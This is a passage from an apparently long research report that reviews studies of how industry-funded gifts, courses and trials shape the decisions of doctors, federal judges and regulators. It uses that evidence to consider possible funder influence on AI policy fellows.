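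Companies also pay senior doctors to lecture. *Medical School Policies on Faculty Participation in Industry-Sponsored Speakers’ Bureaus* (Wieberdink, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements in which a medical school faculty member acts as a company's paid spokesperson and gives up much of the control over the lecture's content. A speaker at the 2015 *Cologne Consensus Conference* said that drug companies fund about a third of accredited continuing medical education courses for qualified doctors worldwide.

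Trainees usually receive small sums. About 12% of American residents received a total of nearly $6.4 million in one academic year, mostly as refreshments, according to *Industry Payments Received by Residents During Training* (2023). Companies don't have to report payments to residents, so the real total is probably higher. In a French survey, *Interactions between Medical Residents and Drug Companies* (2014), 95% of residents had met a sales representative and 85% had received a restaurant invitation from a drug company.

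### What students think of it

Austad and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of about 9,850 medical students. In one large American survey, third-year students had contact with a drug company about once a week. Students tended to think sponsored talks were biased (67% to 92% said so in the clinical years), but many still found them useful. In most of the studies that asked, almost two-thirds of students thought they were immune to marketing. They were less sure that other people were immune. In an Italian survey, 71% said gifts or contact with representatives influenced doctors, while 24% said this affected their own behaviour.

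About 85% of students in two surveys thought it would be wrong for a government official to accept gifts like the ones students got. Placement fellows work in government offices, so these students might have judged the fellows more strictly than themselves.

Eight of the studies reported that students with more industry contact had more favourable views of it. The relationship was weak in a national survey, where students with more contact were slightly less likely to think it inappropriate (a correlation of −0.155). Differences in contact accounted for only about 2% of the variation in that opinion. Students who already liked drug companies may also have gone to more of their events. In the same survey, students at hospitals that restricted marketing had about half as much contact as the others but were only slightly more sceptical, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43.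 Austad and colleagues point out that even this small difference could be due to which students went to which hospitals, rather than to the restrictions.

### Why the restrictions make a natural experiment

In 2002 the American drug industry's trade association issued voluntary guidelines that capped gifts to doctors at less than $100. That same year, the American Medical Student Association began its PharmFree campaign against drug marketing, and from 2007 it graded every medical school's policy. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended a ban on all gifts (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013, *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing*). The share of schools with an A rose from 4.7% in 2008 to 25.9% in 2013 (*The hidden influence*, 2025).

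Medical schools restricted drug-company contact at different times and to different degrees, so researchers could compare groups of graduates. Each school's policy applied to all its students, including those who would have accepted company meals, so comparing graduates from before and after the policy largely avoids selection bias.

Some selection bias could remain if students sceptical of drug companies sought out strict schools. This seems unlikely to have mattered much for the earliest policies, because the student association had not yet published grades for schools' policies and many of the schools were following state laws or military rules. It is a bigger concern for later policies, which applicants could look up.

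### The McMaster residents

In 1992, McMaster University in Ontario restricted sales representatives' contact with its internal medicine residents. Its guidelines rested partly on the principle that residents and faculty should set the educational agenda, according to *Development of residency program guidelines for interaction with the pharmaceutical industry*. McCormick and colleagues (2001) surveyed doctors some years after training, including 25 who had trained at McMaster under the policy, 17 who had trained there before it and 157 from the University of Toronto, which had no such policy.

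Topping (2002), in the *CJEM Journal Club*, reports that the odds of finding representatives' information useful among doctors who had trained under the policy were 0.44 times those of the Toronto group and 0.39 times those of earlier McMaster residents. The McMaster comparison is fairer because both groups trained at the same university, but it included so few people that the true odds ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13 to 1.22. The Toronto result is statistically firmer, but could reflect other differences between the two universities.

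The policy did not stop doctors from meeting representatives. In all three groups, 88% still saw them in their offices. In *Encounters with pharmaceutical sales representatives among practicing internists*, Ferguson, Rhim and colleagues (1999) similarly found that American doctors from restrictive residencies were about as likely as others to meet representatives and to accept free samples. Their survey drew replies from 346 doctors, 40% of those who received it.

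These two surveys are compatible. Doctors might trust representatives less but keep meeting them because they are busy and want the samples. If so, counting meetings would miss the effect, and prescriptions would be a better measure.

Topping doubted that a ban was enough on its own, because residents will eventually have to deal with drug companies and a ban does not teach them how to judge what the companies tell them. Topping also noted that three of the McCormick paper's four authors had ties to drug companies.

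### New psychiatric drugs

King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, compared prescriptions written by two groups of graduates from 14 American medical schools that restricted gifts by 2004. One group graduated before their school's policy began, and the other graduated under it in 2003 or 2004. The prescriptions were from July 2008 to March 2009, four to six years after the second group graduated.

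Younger doctors might prescribe differently from older ones regardless of their school's gift policy. To account for this, King and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with a comparison group who graduated in the same years from 20 schools that did not restrict gifts until 2008, after these doctors had left. They matched the doctors on specialty and prescribing volume.

King and colleagues measured how often doctors chose a newly marketed drug over older ones of the same type. The new drugs were lisdexamfetamine (a stimulant), paliperidone (an antipsychotic) and desvenlafaxine (an antidepressant). None was a major advance on existing treatments. They were the only new pills in the three drug classes for which the researchers had data, so the researchers had little opportunity to pick convenient examples.

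| Graduates | Lisdexamfetamine, share of stimulant prescriptions | Paliperidone, share of antipsychotic prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Early-policy schools, before the policy | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Early-policy schools, under the policy | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Matched schools, earlier graduates | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Matched schools, later graduates | 9.1% | 1.4% |

For lisdexamfetamine, the difference-in-differences is (5.9 − 7.4) − (9.1 − 8.3) = −2.3 percentage points. For paliperidone, it is (0.5 − 1.7) − (1.4 − 1.2) = −1.4 points. After adjusting for specialty, how patients paid and several other factors, King and colleagues estimated odds ratios of 0.44 for lisdexamfetamine and 0.25 for paliperidone.

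The result for desvenlafaxine went the other way, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 3.03), so the data are consistent with a moderate fall, no effect or a large rise. King and colleagues attribute this mostly to unusually high prescribing among the earlier graduates of the matched schools. The drug had also been on sale for only five months when the data began, perhaps too short a time for much of a pattern to form.

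The two positive results are less certain than their odds ratios make them look. For lisdexamfetamine, the unadjusted ratio calculated from the shares in the table is about 0.71, so much of the reported effect depends on the statistical model. For paliperidone, the unadjusted and adjusted ratios are both about 0.25, but only 102 of the 1,172 doctors in that comparison prescribed the drug.

Some supporting evidence comes from schools that adopted their policy by 2002, whose students were under it for at least half of their degree. The odds ratio for lisdexamfetamine at these schools was 0.21, about half the main estimate. King and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the rules themselves or from teaching about drug marketing that may have accompanied them.

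### Psychiatry residencies

In *Does exposure to conflict of interest policies in psychiatry residency affect antidepressant prescribing?*, Epstein, Busch and colleagues (2013) studied 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 residency programmes. About half finished residency in 2001, before the policies, and half in 2008. The researchers sorted the programmes by how strict their 2008 policies were on ten matters, including gifts, meals, sales visits and industry support for trainees. They compared the 901,805 new antidepressant prescriptions that these psychiatrists' patients filled in 2009.

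The 2008 graduates prescribed heavily promoted antidepressants less than the 2001 graduates did, whatever their programme's policy. But the drop was 4.3 percentage points larger for graduates of the strictest programmes than for those of the most lenient (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.0), and 3.6 points larger than for those of the middle group. Results for brand-name drugs in general were similar.

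The 2001 graduates of strict and lenient programmes prescribed at similar rates, which suggests that the programmes were alike before the policies. But the strictest programmes trained only 19% of the sample, or about 310 psychiatrists. The 2008 graduates were also in their first year of practice, so the study can't show whether the difference lasted. Programmes that chose strict rules may also have had more sceptical teachers, and residents could have picked up that scepticism even if the drug-company lunches had continued.

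### Limits on visits to practising doctors

The largest study, *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017), covers doctors who had already finished training. It followed 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. Using more than 16 million prescriptions, it compared changes in their prescribing with changes among 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such a policy.

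Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of prescriptions in its class. Afterwards its share fell by 1.67 percentage points, or nearly 9%, relative to the comparison doctors, while the share of the average unpromoted drug rose by 0.84 points. The fall was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes but at only nine of the 19 centres.

Strict rules seem to have affected prescribing. It changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that regulated gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce both, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures. Less strict rules can easily go unnoticed. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) mentions interviews at two Californian universities in which fewer than half of clinical researchers could describe their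 own institution's policy.

None of the 19 centres banned sales visits completely, and the most common new rule banned meals and other small gifts. Rea (2017) reports in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* that Larkin took this as a sign that the gifts themselves influence doctors. That is plausible, though representatives who can't bring lunch may also get less time with doctors.

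CVS Caremark, which manages prescription drug benefits, supplied this study's data and employed two of its authors. Such firms can gain when doctors switch to cheaper drugs, so the company may have had an interest in the result. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for the research.

### Sponsored courses and direct payments

Evidence on sponsored education is older and weaker. A German guideline, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital* (2016), cites research in which company-funded courses raised prescriptions of the sponsor's drug by 5.5% to 18.7%. It also cites increases of 4.5 to 10 times after sponsored travel. The travel figures compare prescribing before and after a trip, and prescriptions of a new drug may have been rising anyway.

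A later review, *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), found nine studies of gifts. Five linked gifts to more frequent, worse or more expensive prescribing, and three had mixed results that depended on the type of gift. The reviewers judged four of the nine to be at high risk of bias.

Studies that compare paid and unpaid doctors at a single time are hard to interpret because companies choose whom to pay. In *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* (2017), the average cost of a prescription was $114 for doctors who received less than $500 a year in gifts and $85 for those who received nothing. The paper accepts that companies might have targeted doctors who already prescribed expensive drugs, but argues that the end result would be the same because gifts would help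 to maintain the pattern. This doesn't follow, because those doctors might have kept prescribing the same drugs without gifts.

Tracking prescriptions over time gives better evidence. In *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, Agha and Zeltzer (2022) examined prescriptions of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, before and after drug companies paid doctors. The payments raised prescriptions of the promoted drugs by 23% over three years, and a quarter of that increase came through the paid doctors' unpaid peers. Comparing only paid doctors with unpaid ones would therefore miss part of the effect, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

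Agha and Zeltzer also provide evidence on whether marketing simply informs doctors about good drugs. Prescriptions rose both for patients who were supposed to get the drug and for those for whom it was medically inadvisable. Better information should have increased prescriptions for the first group and reduced them for the second.

*The cost of influence* (2024) estimates that each dollar a doctor received raised diabetes drug costs by $23. An earlier version, *The Cost of Influence* (2022), put the figure at $30 and estimated that a ban on gifts would reduce diabetes drug costs by 3–4%. The overall effect can be small despite the large effect per dollar because most gifts are cheap. Doctors' responses varied widely, mainly according to how much their patients had to pay out of pocket for drugs.

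Much of the newest research still uses crude measures of contact. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (2026) reviews ten studies of painkiller prescribing. Nine rely on the US government's public register of payments, and only one examines hospitals' restrictions. In eight of the ten, at least one analysis compares doctors who received any payment with doctors who received none, so a single meal counts the same as a speaking contract.

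### How far this carries over to AI policy

Like AI policy fellows, medical trainees are early in their careers and learn from senior people whose approval they need. In both groups, any effect of a sponsor's generosity would show up years later, in decisions that affect other people. Continuing medical education is fairly similar to the AI training for government leaders that Google.org and Microsoft support, since in both cases a seller helps pay for lessons on its own kind of product.

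But prescribing a brand of antidepressant is quite different from holding a policy position. Doctors make the same choice many times a week, often between drugs that work about equally well, and don't have to defend it in public. Someone who argues for licensing AI companies has to give reasons, which opponents will attack. The closest equivalents to prescribing in a Senate office are probably small, repeated decisions, such as which expert to call for advice or whose briefing to read first. A fellow's habits could favour a funder even if their stated views never changed.

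Doctors and AI policy fellows also differ in their contact with industry after training. Nearly all doctors go on meeting drug-company sales representatives. Strict training may have worked by making doctors more resistant to those later visits, as Epstein and colleagues suggest when they say the policies help to "inoculate" doctors. A former fellow may never hear from the original donor again, and so would have no later sales pitch to resist. Other fellows stay in their programme's network, move to a think tank with the same funder or go to work for an AI company. For them, early trust in a funder's people and ideas could matter for much longer.

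These studies are also better evidence about company funding than about funder-linked philanthropy. Drug companies want doctors to prescribe particular products, and every representative's visit serves that purpose. A foundation that pays for a fellowship may only want its fellows to take catastrophic risk seriously. It could still gain the kind of trust that the McMaster residents seem to have withheld from representatives, but none of these studies tests this. They also measure what happens when a school stops lunches and sales visits, which is very different from someone losing a salary.

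The method used in the medical-school studies could be applied to AI policy programmes more readily than their numerical results. TechCongress stopped taking money from technology donors, and HIIG replaced Google as its main funder after 2023. In principle, researchers could compare people who were at these organisations before and after the change with people at similar organisations whose funding stayed the same. They would also need to check whether the new funding attracted different applicants.

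The main obstacle would be sample size. If researchers surveyed 100 people in each of the four groups and about half of each group supported some policy, the margin of error on the difference-in-differences would be about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 4.3 points, the size of the effect in the psychiatry study, would take about 2,000 people in each group, but Horizon had only a little over 100 fellows and alumni in total.

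## A business-funded economics course for US judges

US federal judges publish thousands of decisions a year, so researchers can look for changes in their thinking without surveying them. Between 1976 and 1998, almost half of these judges took an economics course partly funded by corporations and pro-business foundations. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) reports that judges who took the course ruled against regulators more often afterwards and sent more defendants to prison. The direction of these changes is fairly believable, but some of the largest estimates are fragile.

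### The Manne programme

Henry Manne was a leading figure in law and economics, a movement whose members assess legal rules mainly by their costs and benefits. Under this approach, for example, a company should take a precaution only if it costs less than the chance of an accident times the loss the accident would cause. Manne's Law and Economics Center began at the University of Miami in 1974 and opened the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976.

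The course lasted three weeks at first and later two. Classes ran six days a week, sometimes from nine in the morning until ten at night. The centre covered all expenses, including a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families.

According to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*, the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors to the centre in 1980, including Exxon, Ford, Pfizer and U.S. Steel. These companies regularly had cases in the federal courts. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they had not known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions anyway.

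Manne raised money by stressing antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. He recalled writing to eleven major corporations and receiving $10,000 from each within weeks.

Manne let any federal judge apply and admitted them in order of application, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular contributors wanted to reach. From the second year until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended it.

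Judges of both parties liked the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised its teaching of statistics. Robert Carter, a trial judge who described himself as a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he said they had taught him that "social good comes at a price", which he had never thought through.

### How the study separates the course from the judge

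The figures below come from Ash and colleagues' October 2024 version of the paper. It covers about 200,000 cases in the federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences in the trial courts from 1992 to 2003. The basic model is

outcome = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × (1 if the judge has already attended) + error

The outcome might be 1 if a judge votes against a government agency and 0 otherwise. The judge effect removes the influence of a judge's permanent traits, such as a lifelong liking for free markets. The court-and-year effect removes the influence of anything that affected a whole court in one year. Federal courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so colleagues on the same court in the same year hear similar cases. With both effects removed, γ is the average change in a judge's decisions after the course. The method is a form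 of difference-in-differences, as in the studies of medical schools.

Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended the course at some point. For example, they might compare a judge who attended in 1980 with two judges serving alongside them who attended in 1977 and 1986. The main analysis excludes judges who never attended because their decisions were already following different trends.

This largely deals with the problem that judges who like economics are more likely to sign up. A judge could still have signed up in a particular year because their views were changing, but the queue made the year they attended partly a matter of luck. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, but a judge's party did not predict when they went. Older judges tended to go earlier.

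The comparison group eventually takes the course too. That leaves no one in the study who hasn't taken it, so the study has no clean estimate of the course's long-run effects.

### Language, votes and sentences

The table gives the main short-run estimates, which cover about six years before and after the course in the appeals courts and five in the trial courts. The last column gives the range within 1.96 standard errors of each estimate.

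| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +6 points | −9 to 20 |
| Prison sentence imposed | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
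| Length of sentence | +20% | 0% to 43% |

Ash and colleagues measured judges' language with software that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by its closeness to terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". In the short run, scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations after the course, across different versions of the model. Judges did not use more statistical vocabulary after the course, so they seem to have picked up the concepts of economics but not its quantitative methods.

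The agencies in the second row include the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces union rights, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The increase is 17 points when the comparison covers all the years in the data. Ash and colleagues cite a 1993 case about polluted groundwater in which Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the EPA's decision to provide another water supply. He objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". The ruling fits what the course taught, though Jolly might have decided the same way without it.

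The estimates for conservative votes rely on hand-coded data that cover only 5% of cases, which is why their intervals are so wide.

The sentencing results are more surprising, because the course did not emphasise criminal law, and economics can support either leniency or severity. Harsher sentences may deter crime, but prisons are expensive and prisoners don't work. About 44% of sentences in the data involved prison. The estimate for sentence length comes from a model that uses the logarithm of length, so a coefficient of 0.179 means an increase of about 20% (e^0.179 − 1). Sentencing guidelines limited judges' freedom over length in these years. Over the longer period, the estimate falls to about 8% and is no longer statistically significant.

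### The persuasion rate

To compare the course with other attempts at persuasion, Ash and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their decision among those who could have:

persuasion rate = 100 × Δy / (Δe × (1 − y₀))

Here Δy is the change in the share of conservative votes in economic cases, Δe is the difference in exposure to the course, and y₀ is the share of votes that were already conservative. Δe is 1 because everyone who attended was exposed. With Δy at 0.05 and y₀ at 0.46, the rate is 100 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.46), or about 9%. Without the course, 54 of every 100 votes would not have been conservative, and the course changed about five of them.

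The course looks about as persuasive as partisan television. Earlier studies estimated a persuasion rate of 11.6% for Fox News on Republican voting, and 19.5% for a ten-week Washington Post subscription on Democratic voting.

But 0.05 is a weak basis for this comparison. It is the long-run estimate, and its standard error is 0.07, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a 9-point fall to a 19-point rise. The persuasion rate could then be anywhere from −16% to 35%. The short-run estimate of 30 points would give a rate of 56%. Ash and colleagues reasonably chose 0.05 as their most cautious figure, but it can't show that the course persuaded anyone.

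They also used it to estimate how much of the general rise in judicial conservatism came from the course. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so the course's contribution was 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. According to The Intercept, the estimated share was 28% to 42% in a 2018 draft of the paper.

### How firm the results are

There are several problems with the evidence that the course led judges to vote against agencies more often. Judges were already moving in that direction in the three years before they attended. This earlier trend disappears under some reasonable changes to the model, such as accounting for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended. Ash and colleagues still accept that some judges may have signed up because they were already becoming more conservative.

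The result also depends on how cases are weighted. In the main analysis, each judge counts equally in each year, however few cases they heard. If every case counts equally, the 16-point increase in agency votes becomes a fall of 0.8 points, and the effect on language shrinks from 0.36 to 0.10 standard deviations. Capping the most extreme weights leaves an increase in agency votes of about 12 points.

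Ash and colleagues attribute this to the course having larger effects in the early years, when the courts heard fewer cases. The language results fit this explanation, with an estimate of 0.47 for the years before 1987. The votes fit it less well, because the estimate for those years is 16.5 points, close to the 15.7 for the whole period.

The 16-point increase is also hard to take literally. Judges in the paper's summary statistics voted against these agencies 87% of the time, which leaves room for an increase of only 13 points, though judges who later attended may have started from a lower rate. The 2018 draft found an increase of about 5 points, but it used a different set of cases. It also found that judges who had never attended used more economics language after sitting with colleagues who had. The later version finds little evidence of this.

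The increase in prison sentences is a more robust result. Ash and colleagues find an increase in all 24 versions of the analysis they report, including those that count every case equally and those that add judges who never attended. But the result fails one demanding test, which allows for the possibility that sentencing by the judges who attended was already changing at an uneven pace.

When the comparison includes judges who never attended the course, votes against agencies still rise, by 10 points, after attendance, but the effect on language disappears. Ash and colleagues suspect that the judges who never attended were learning economics elsewhere, since it had spread through the law schools by the 1980s.

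### The sponsor or the subject

Federal judges hold their posts for life, so they did not need another grant or a job from the sponsors. Many didn't know who the sponsors were. The companies also had no obvious interest in how many defendants in ordinary criminal cases went to prison. This makes it unlikely that the judges were returning a favour to Exxon or Ford, as the students in Munich did with the producers who gave them gifts.

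It seems more likely that the teaching changed the judges' minds. Ash and colleagues argue that economics is unusually persuasive to sceptical professionals because economists have to follow an analysis through, even when its result is unwelcome. They also note that the course taught only mainstream economics.

However, Manne chose the speakers and which parts of mainstream economics they taught the judges. Some speakers were liberals, but they mostly covered safe subjects. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, usually talked about personal investments. Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the price of wine from the weather. George Priest, a conservative law professor who often taught on the course, wrote that a liberal economist teaching supply and demand was "hardly dangerous".

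Conservative speakers addressed regulation more directly. Armen Alchian told the judges that he would refuse to use a magic capsule to clean Los Angeles's air, because cleaner air would raise poor Black tenants' rent by $20 a month. A judge might find this argument clever and never hear an environmental economist explain how air pollution harms those tenants' lungs.

The results for drug crimes offer some evidence that the course's content mattered. Milton Friedman always began his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs. After the course, judges imposed prison 8.0 percentage points more often for other crimes but only 4.7 points more often for drug crimes, and the drug-crime increase was not statistically significant. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign of Friedman's influence. But the difference between the two increases is small compared with their margins of error, and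 over the longer period they are almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.1 points.

The centre also kept sending judges material and inviting them to further events. Republican appointees who had attended the course were about 9 percentage points more likely than other Republican appointees to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. This compares different judges, so the gap may reflect who chose to attend. But it may also mean that contacts made at the course mattered as well as the lectures.

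The study can't fully separate the effect of the course's content from the effect of its sponsorship, because no group of judges took the same course with a different sponsor or a different course with the same sponsor. The most likely explanation is that the companies had influence by funding Manne's course rather than someone else's, much as the drug companies did by choosing which heart researchers to fund.

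### Finance training for utility regulators

Training can also shift officials' decisions in ways that cost an industry money. State commissions in the US decide what return the shareholders of gas and electricity companies may earn. *The Utility of Finance* (Azgad-Tromer and Talley, 2017), a preliminary draft, analysed more than 800 such decisions from the US and Canada between 2005 and 2016. The average permitted return was about 10.1%.

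A standard formula in finance, the capital asset pricing model, gives the return that investors should expect for the risk they take:

expected return = risk-free rate + β × (expected market return − risk-free rate)

β measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Utilities usually have a β below 1, so their shareholders should expect less than the market return. The commissions' decisions did not follow the formula. Permitted returns rose relative to US government bonds in a period when utility shares were becoming less risky.

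From 2004, a centre at the University of Colorado held a week-long summer workshop on economics for commissioners and their staff. In 2008 it added a day of finance with six hours of lectures. Commissions that had attended the workshop but had not yet received the finance training are a useful comparison group because they also chose to attend.

Compared with this group, commissions with finance training permitted returns that were 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points lower. By the paper's rough arithmetic, half a point across the whole American industry would be worth about $3 billion a year. But of the eight versions of the estimate, some of which use a broader comparison group, only two are statistically significant at the 5% level.

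The course taught that returns should depend on risk, but trained commissions did not become significantly better at matching the two. They mostly allowed lower returns. They may have remembered a simpler message, that returns were too high, or they may have been changing for some other reason.

Talley taught the finance day every year and says so in the paper. Azgad-Tromer and Talley accept that they can't tell whether another teacher would have had the same effect. They also doubt that following the formula more closely is always good for the public, because commissions may have other legitimate aims, such as a reliable power supply.

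### The Global Antitrust Institute

Manne's centre is now at George Mason University in Virginia. The university's law school also houses the Global Antitrust Institute, which opened in 2014 to teach economics to judges and competition officials around the world. The institute says it has trained more than 250 foreign judges and over 230 enforcement officials.

Some of the companies these officials regulate have helped pay for it. In 2020 the New York Times found that its main donors included Google, Amazon and Qualcomm. The documents behind the story included cheques from Google and Amazon for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Super Punch's *George Mason University's Global Antitrust Institute is bankrolled in large part* (2020). The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* also names Meta as a funder.

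*Big Tech Funds a Think Tank Pushing for Fewer Rules*, a Times story reprinted by Regtech Africa, describes a week-long conference that the institute organised in 2019 at a beachfront hotel in Huntington Beach, California. According to the story, the institute paid most of the costs for 30 officials from 12 countries, who ate $110 steak dinners. Attendees and critics said the conference's message benefited large technology companies, according to ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Qualcomm Support Global Antitrust Institute*.

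The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) used public records to identify nearly 60 US federal judges who had also attended the institute's seminars, in places such as Hawaii, Portugal and Florence. Many were overseeing major antitrust cases by the time of the report.

The *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia records one judge's visit to Maui in 2022. The programme combined basic lessons on supply and demand with a session on competition in digital markets, where the donors do business. Joshua Wright, then a George Mason professor and at one time the institute's executive director, taught the digital markets session.

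The institute says it refuses any donation that would limit how it carries out its mission. Its staff and faculty write the teaching materials, which it says are "not subject to review or approval". It also argues that judges and officials who understand economics make decisions that are better for consumers and innovation.

This is a good answer to the claim that Google edits the lectures, but it doesn't address the concern that companies choose to support teachers who already favour a light approach to antitrust.

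These sources count attendees but don't measure whether judges decided cases differently afterwards. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, points out that the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Facebook relied heavily on academics whom Facebook regularly funds, many of them associated with the institute. The funding could explain this, but the judge might also have cited them because they are prominent in the field.

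One of the few relevant measurements comes from a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which Ash and colleagues cite. It found that judges with law-and-economics training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed. This may be because their rulings were better, or because the losing side expected little sympathy from appeals judges who had taken the same course.

The Manne study is the closest guide to how the institute's seminars might affect judges, but it is least informative about antitrust. Its short-run antitrust estimate is based on only 313 votes. After the course, judges voted against antitrust claims about 1 percentage point more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 29 points less often to 31 points more often. The institute's seminars may also have less effect than Manne's course did in 1980, because they last one week instead of two and many judges now learn some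 economics in law school.

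## Industry-funded and other research compared, in medicine and energy

Companies pay for research as well as courses and free lunches. To check whether their money affects the conclusions, an obvious first step is to compare the studies they fund with studies they don't. Medicine has thousands of clinical trials to compare, and company-funded trials favour the company's product about a quarter more often than others do. In energy policy, the best-known comparison covers more than a million sentences, but it scores them so crudely that the result is hard to interpret.

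### Drug and device trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, published the main review of this subject, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

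The review gives its results as risk ratios, meaning the share of industry-funded studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
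| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Company trials are at least as good as others on the usual measures of quality. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in whether trials assigned patients at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling them, kept track of patients who dropped out, or reported all the outcomes they had planned to report. Company trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

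These checks assess how reliably a trial answered its own question, so they don't detect an unfair question. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, run an impeccable trial and get a favourable result. The checks also can't detect trials that were never published in a journal. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions among the ways sponsors can affect outcomes. In the last row of the table, the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often, which is consistent with spin.

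Unpublished trials could produce a gap of this size by themselves, even if every published trial passed a quality check. Suppose a company and a public agency each run 100 sound trials, and half of each set favour the drug. The agency publishes everything, while the company publishes all 50 of its favourable trials but 29 of the other 50. Favourable results then make up 50% of the agency's published trials and 63% of the company's (50 of 79), a risk ratio of 1.27.

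Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. That seems too strong for a comparison of this kind. Companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that work, which would create some of the gap even if sponsors never interfered.

### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies test more effective drugs than other funders do, and also choose worse drugs to compare them with. To remove both effects, Oostrom compared only trials that tested the same pair of treatments but had different funders.

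The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All the trials were randomised and blinded.

The antidepressant paroxetine shows how the calculation works. The table gives the average share of patients who responded to treatment.

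| Funding of the trials | Paroxetine | Placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's manufacturer or marketer involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of sponsorship is therefore 14 percentage points.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, sponsorship made a drug look 49% more effective. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come out best in their trial, compared with an average chance of 39%. The effect is somewhat smaller but still clear after accounting for how long each drug had been on the market. The antidepressant trials account for most of the effect, and the smaller set of antipsychotic trials shows no clear effect.

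Oostrom found that trial design explained little of the effect, because trials with different funders were similar in length, dosage and the kinds of patients they enrolled. Selective publication explained most of the effect, which shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. The effect was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes unpublished ones easier to notice.

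Most of the people who ran these trials may therefore have reported their findings honestly. The bias seems to have entered mostly when someone decided which trials to publish, much as in Weatherall and colleagues' model of selective sharing. Something similar could happen at a think tank if staff quietly dropped a report that was going to disappoint a funder. Nobody keeps a register of abandoned policy reports, so a comparison of published ones couldn't be corrected the way Oostrom corrected the drug data.

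The effect was 83% when both sets of trials had industry funding, and 39% when the comparison was with trials that no drug company had sponsored. Two companies with opposite interests pull the results in opposite directions. This matters for AI policy if people hope that rival funders will correct each other's bias. A congressional aide who reads work from both sides may get a balanced picture, but an aide who reads only one side's work could be further from the truth than if neither side had paid for research.

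### Guidelines, committees and opinion pieces

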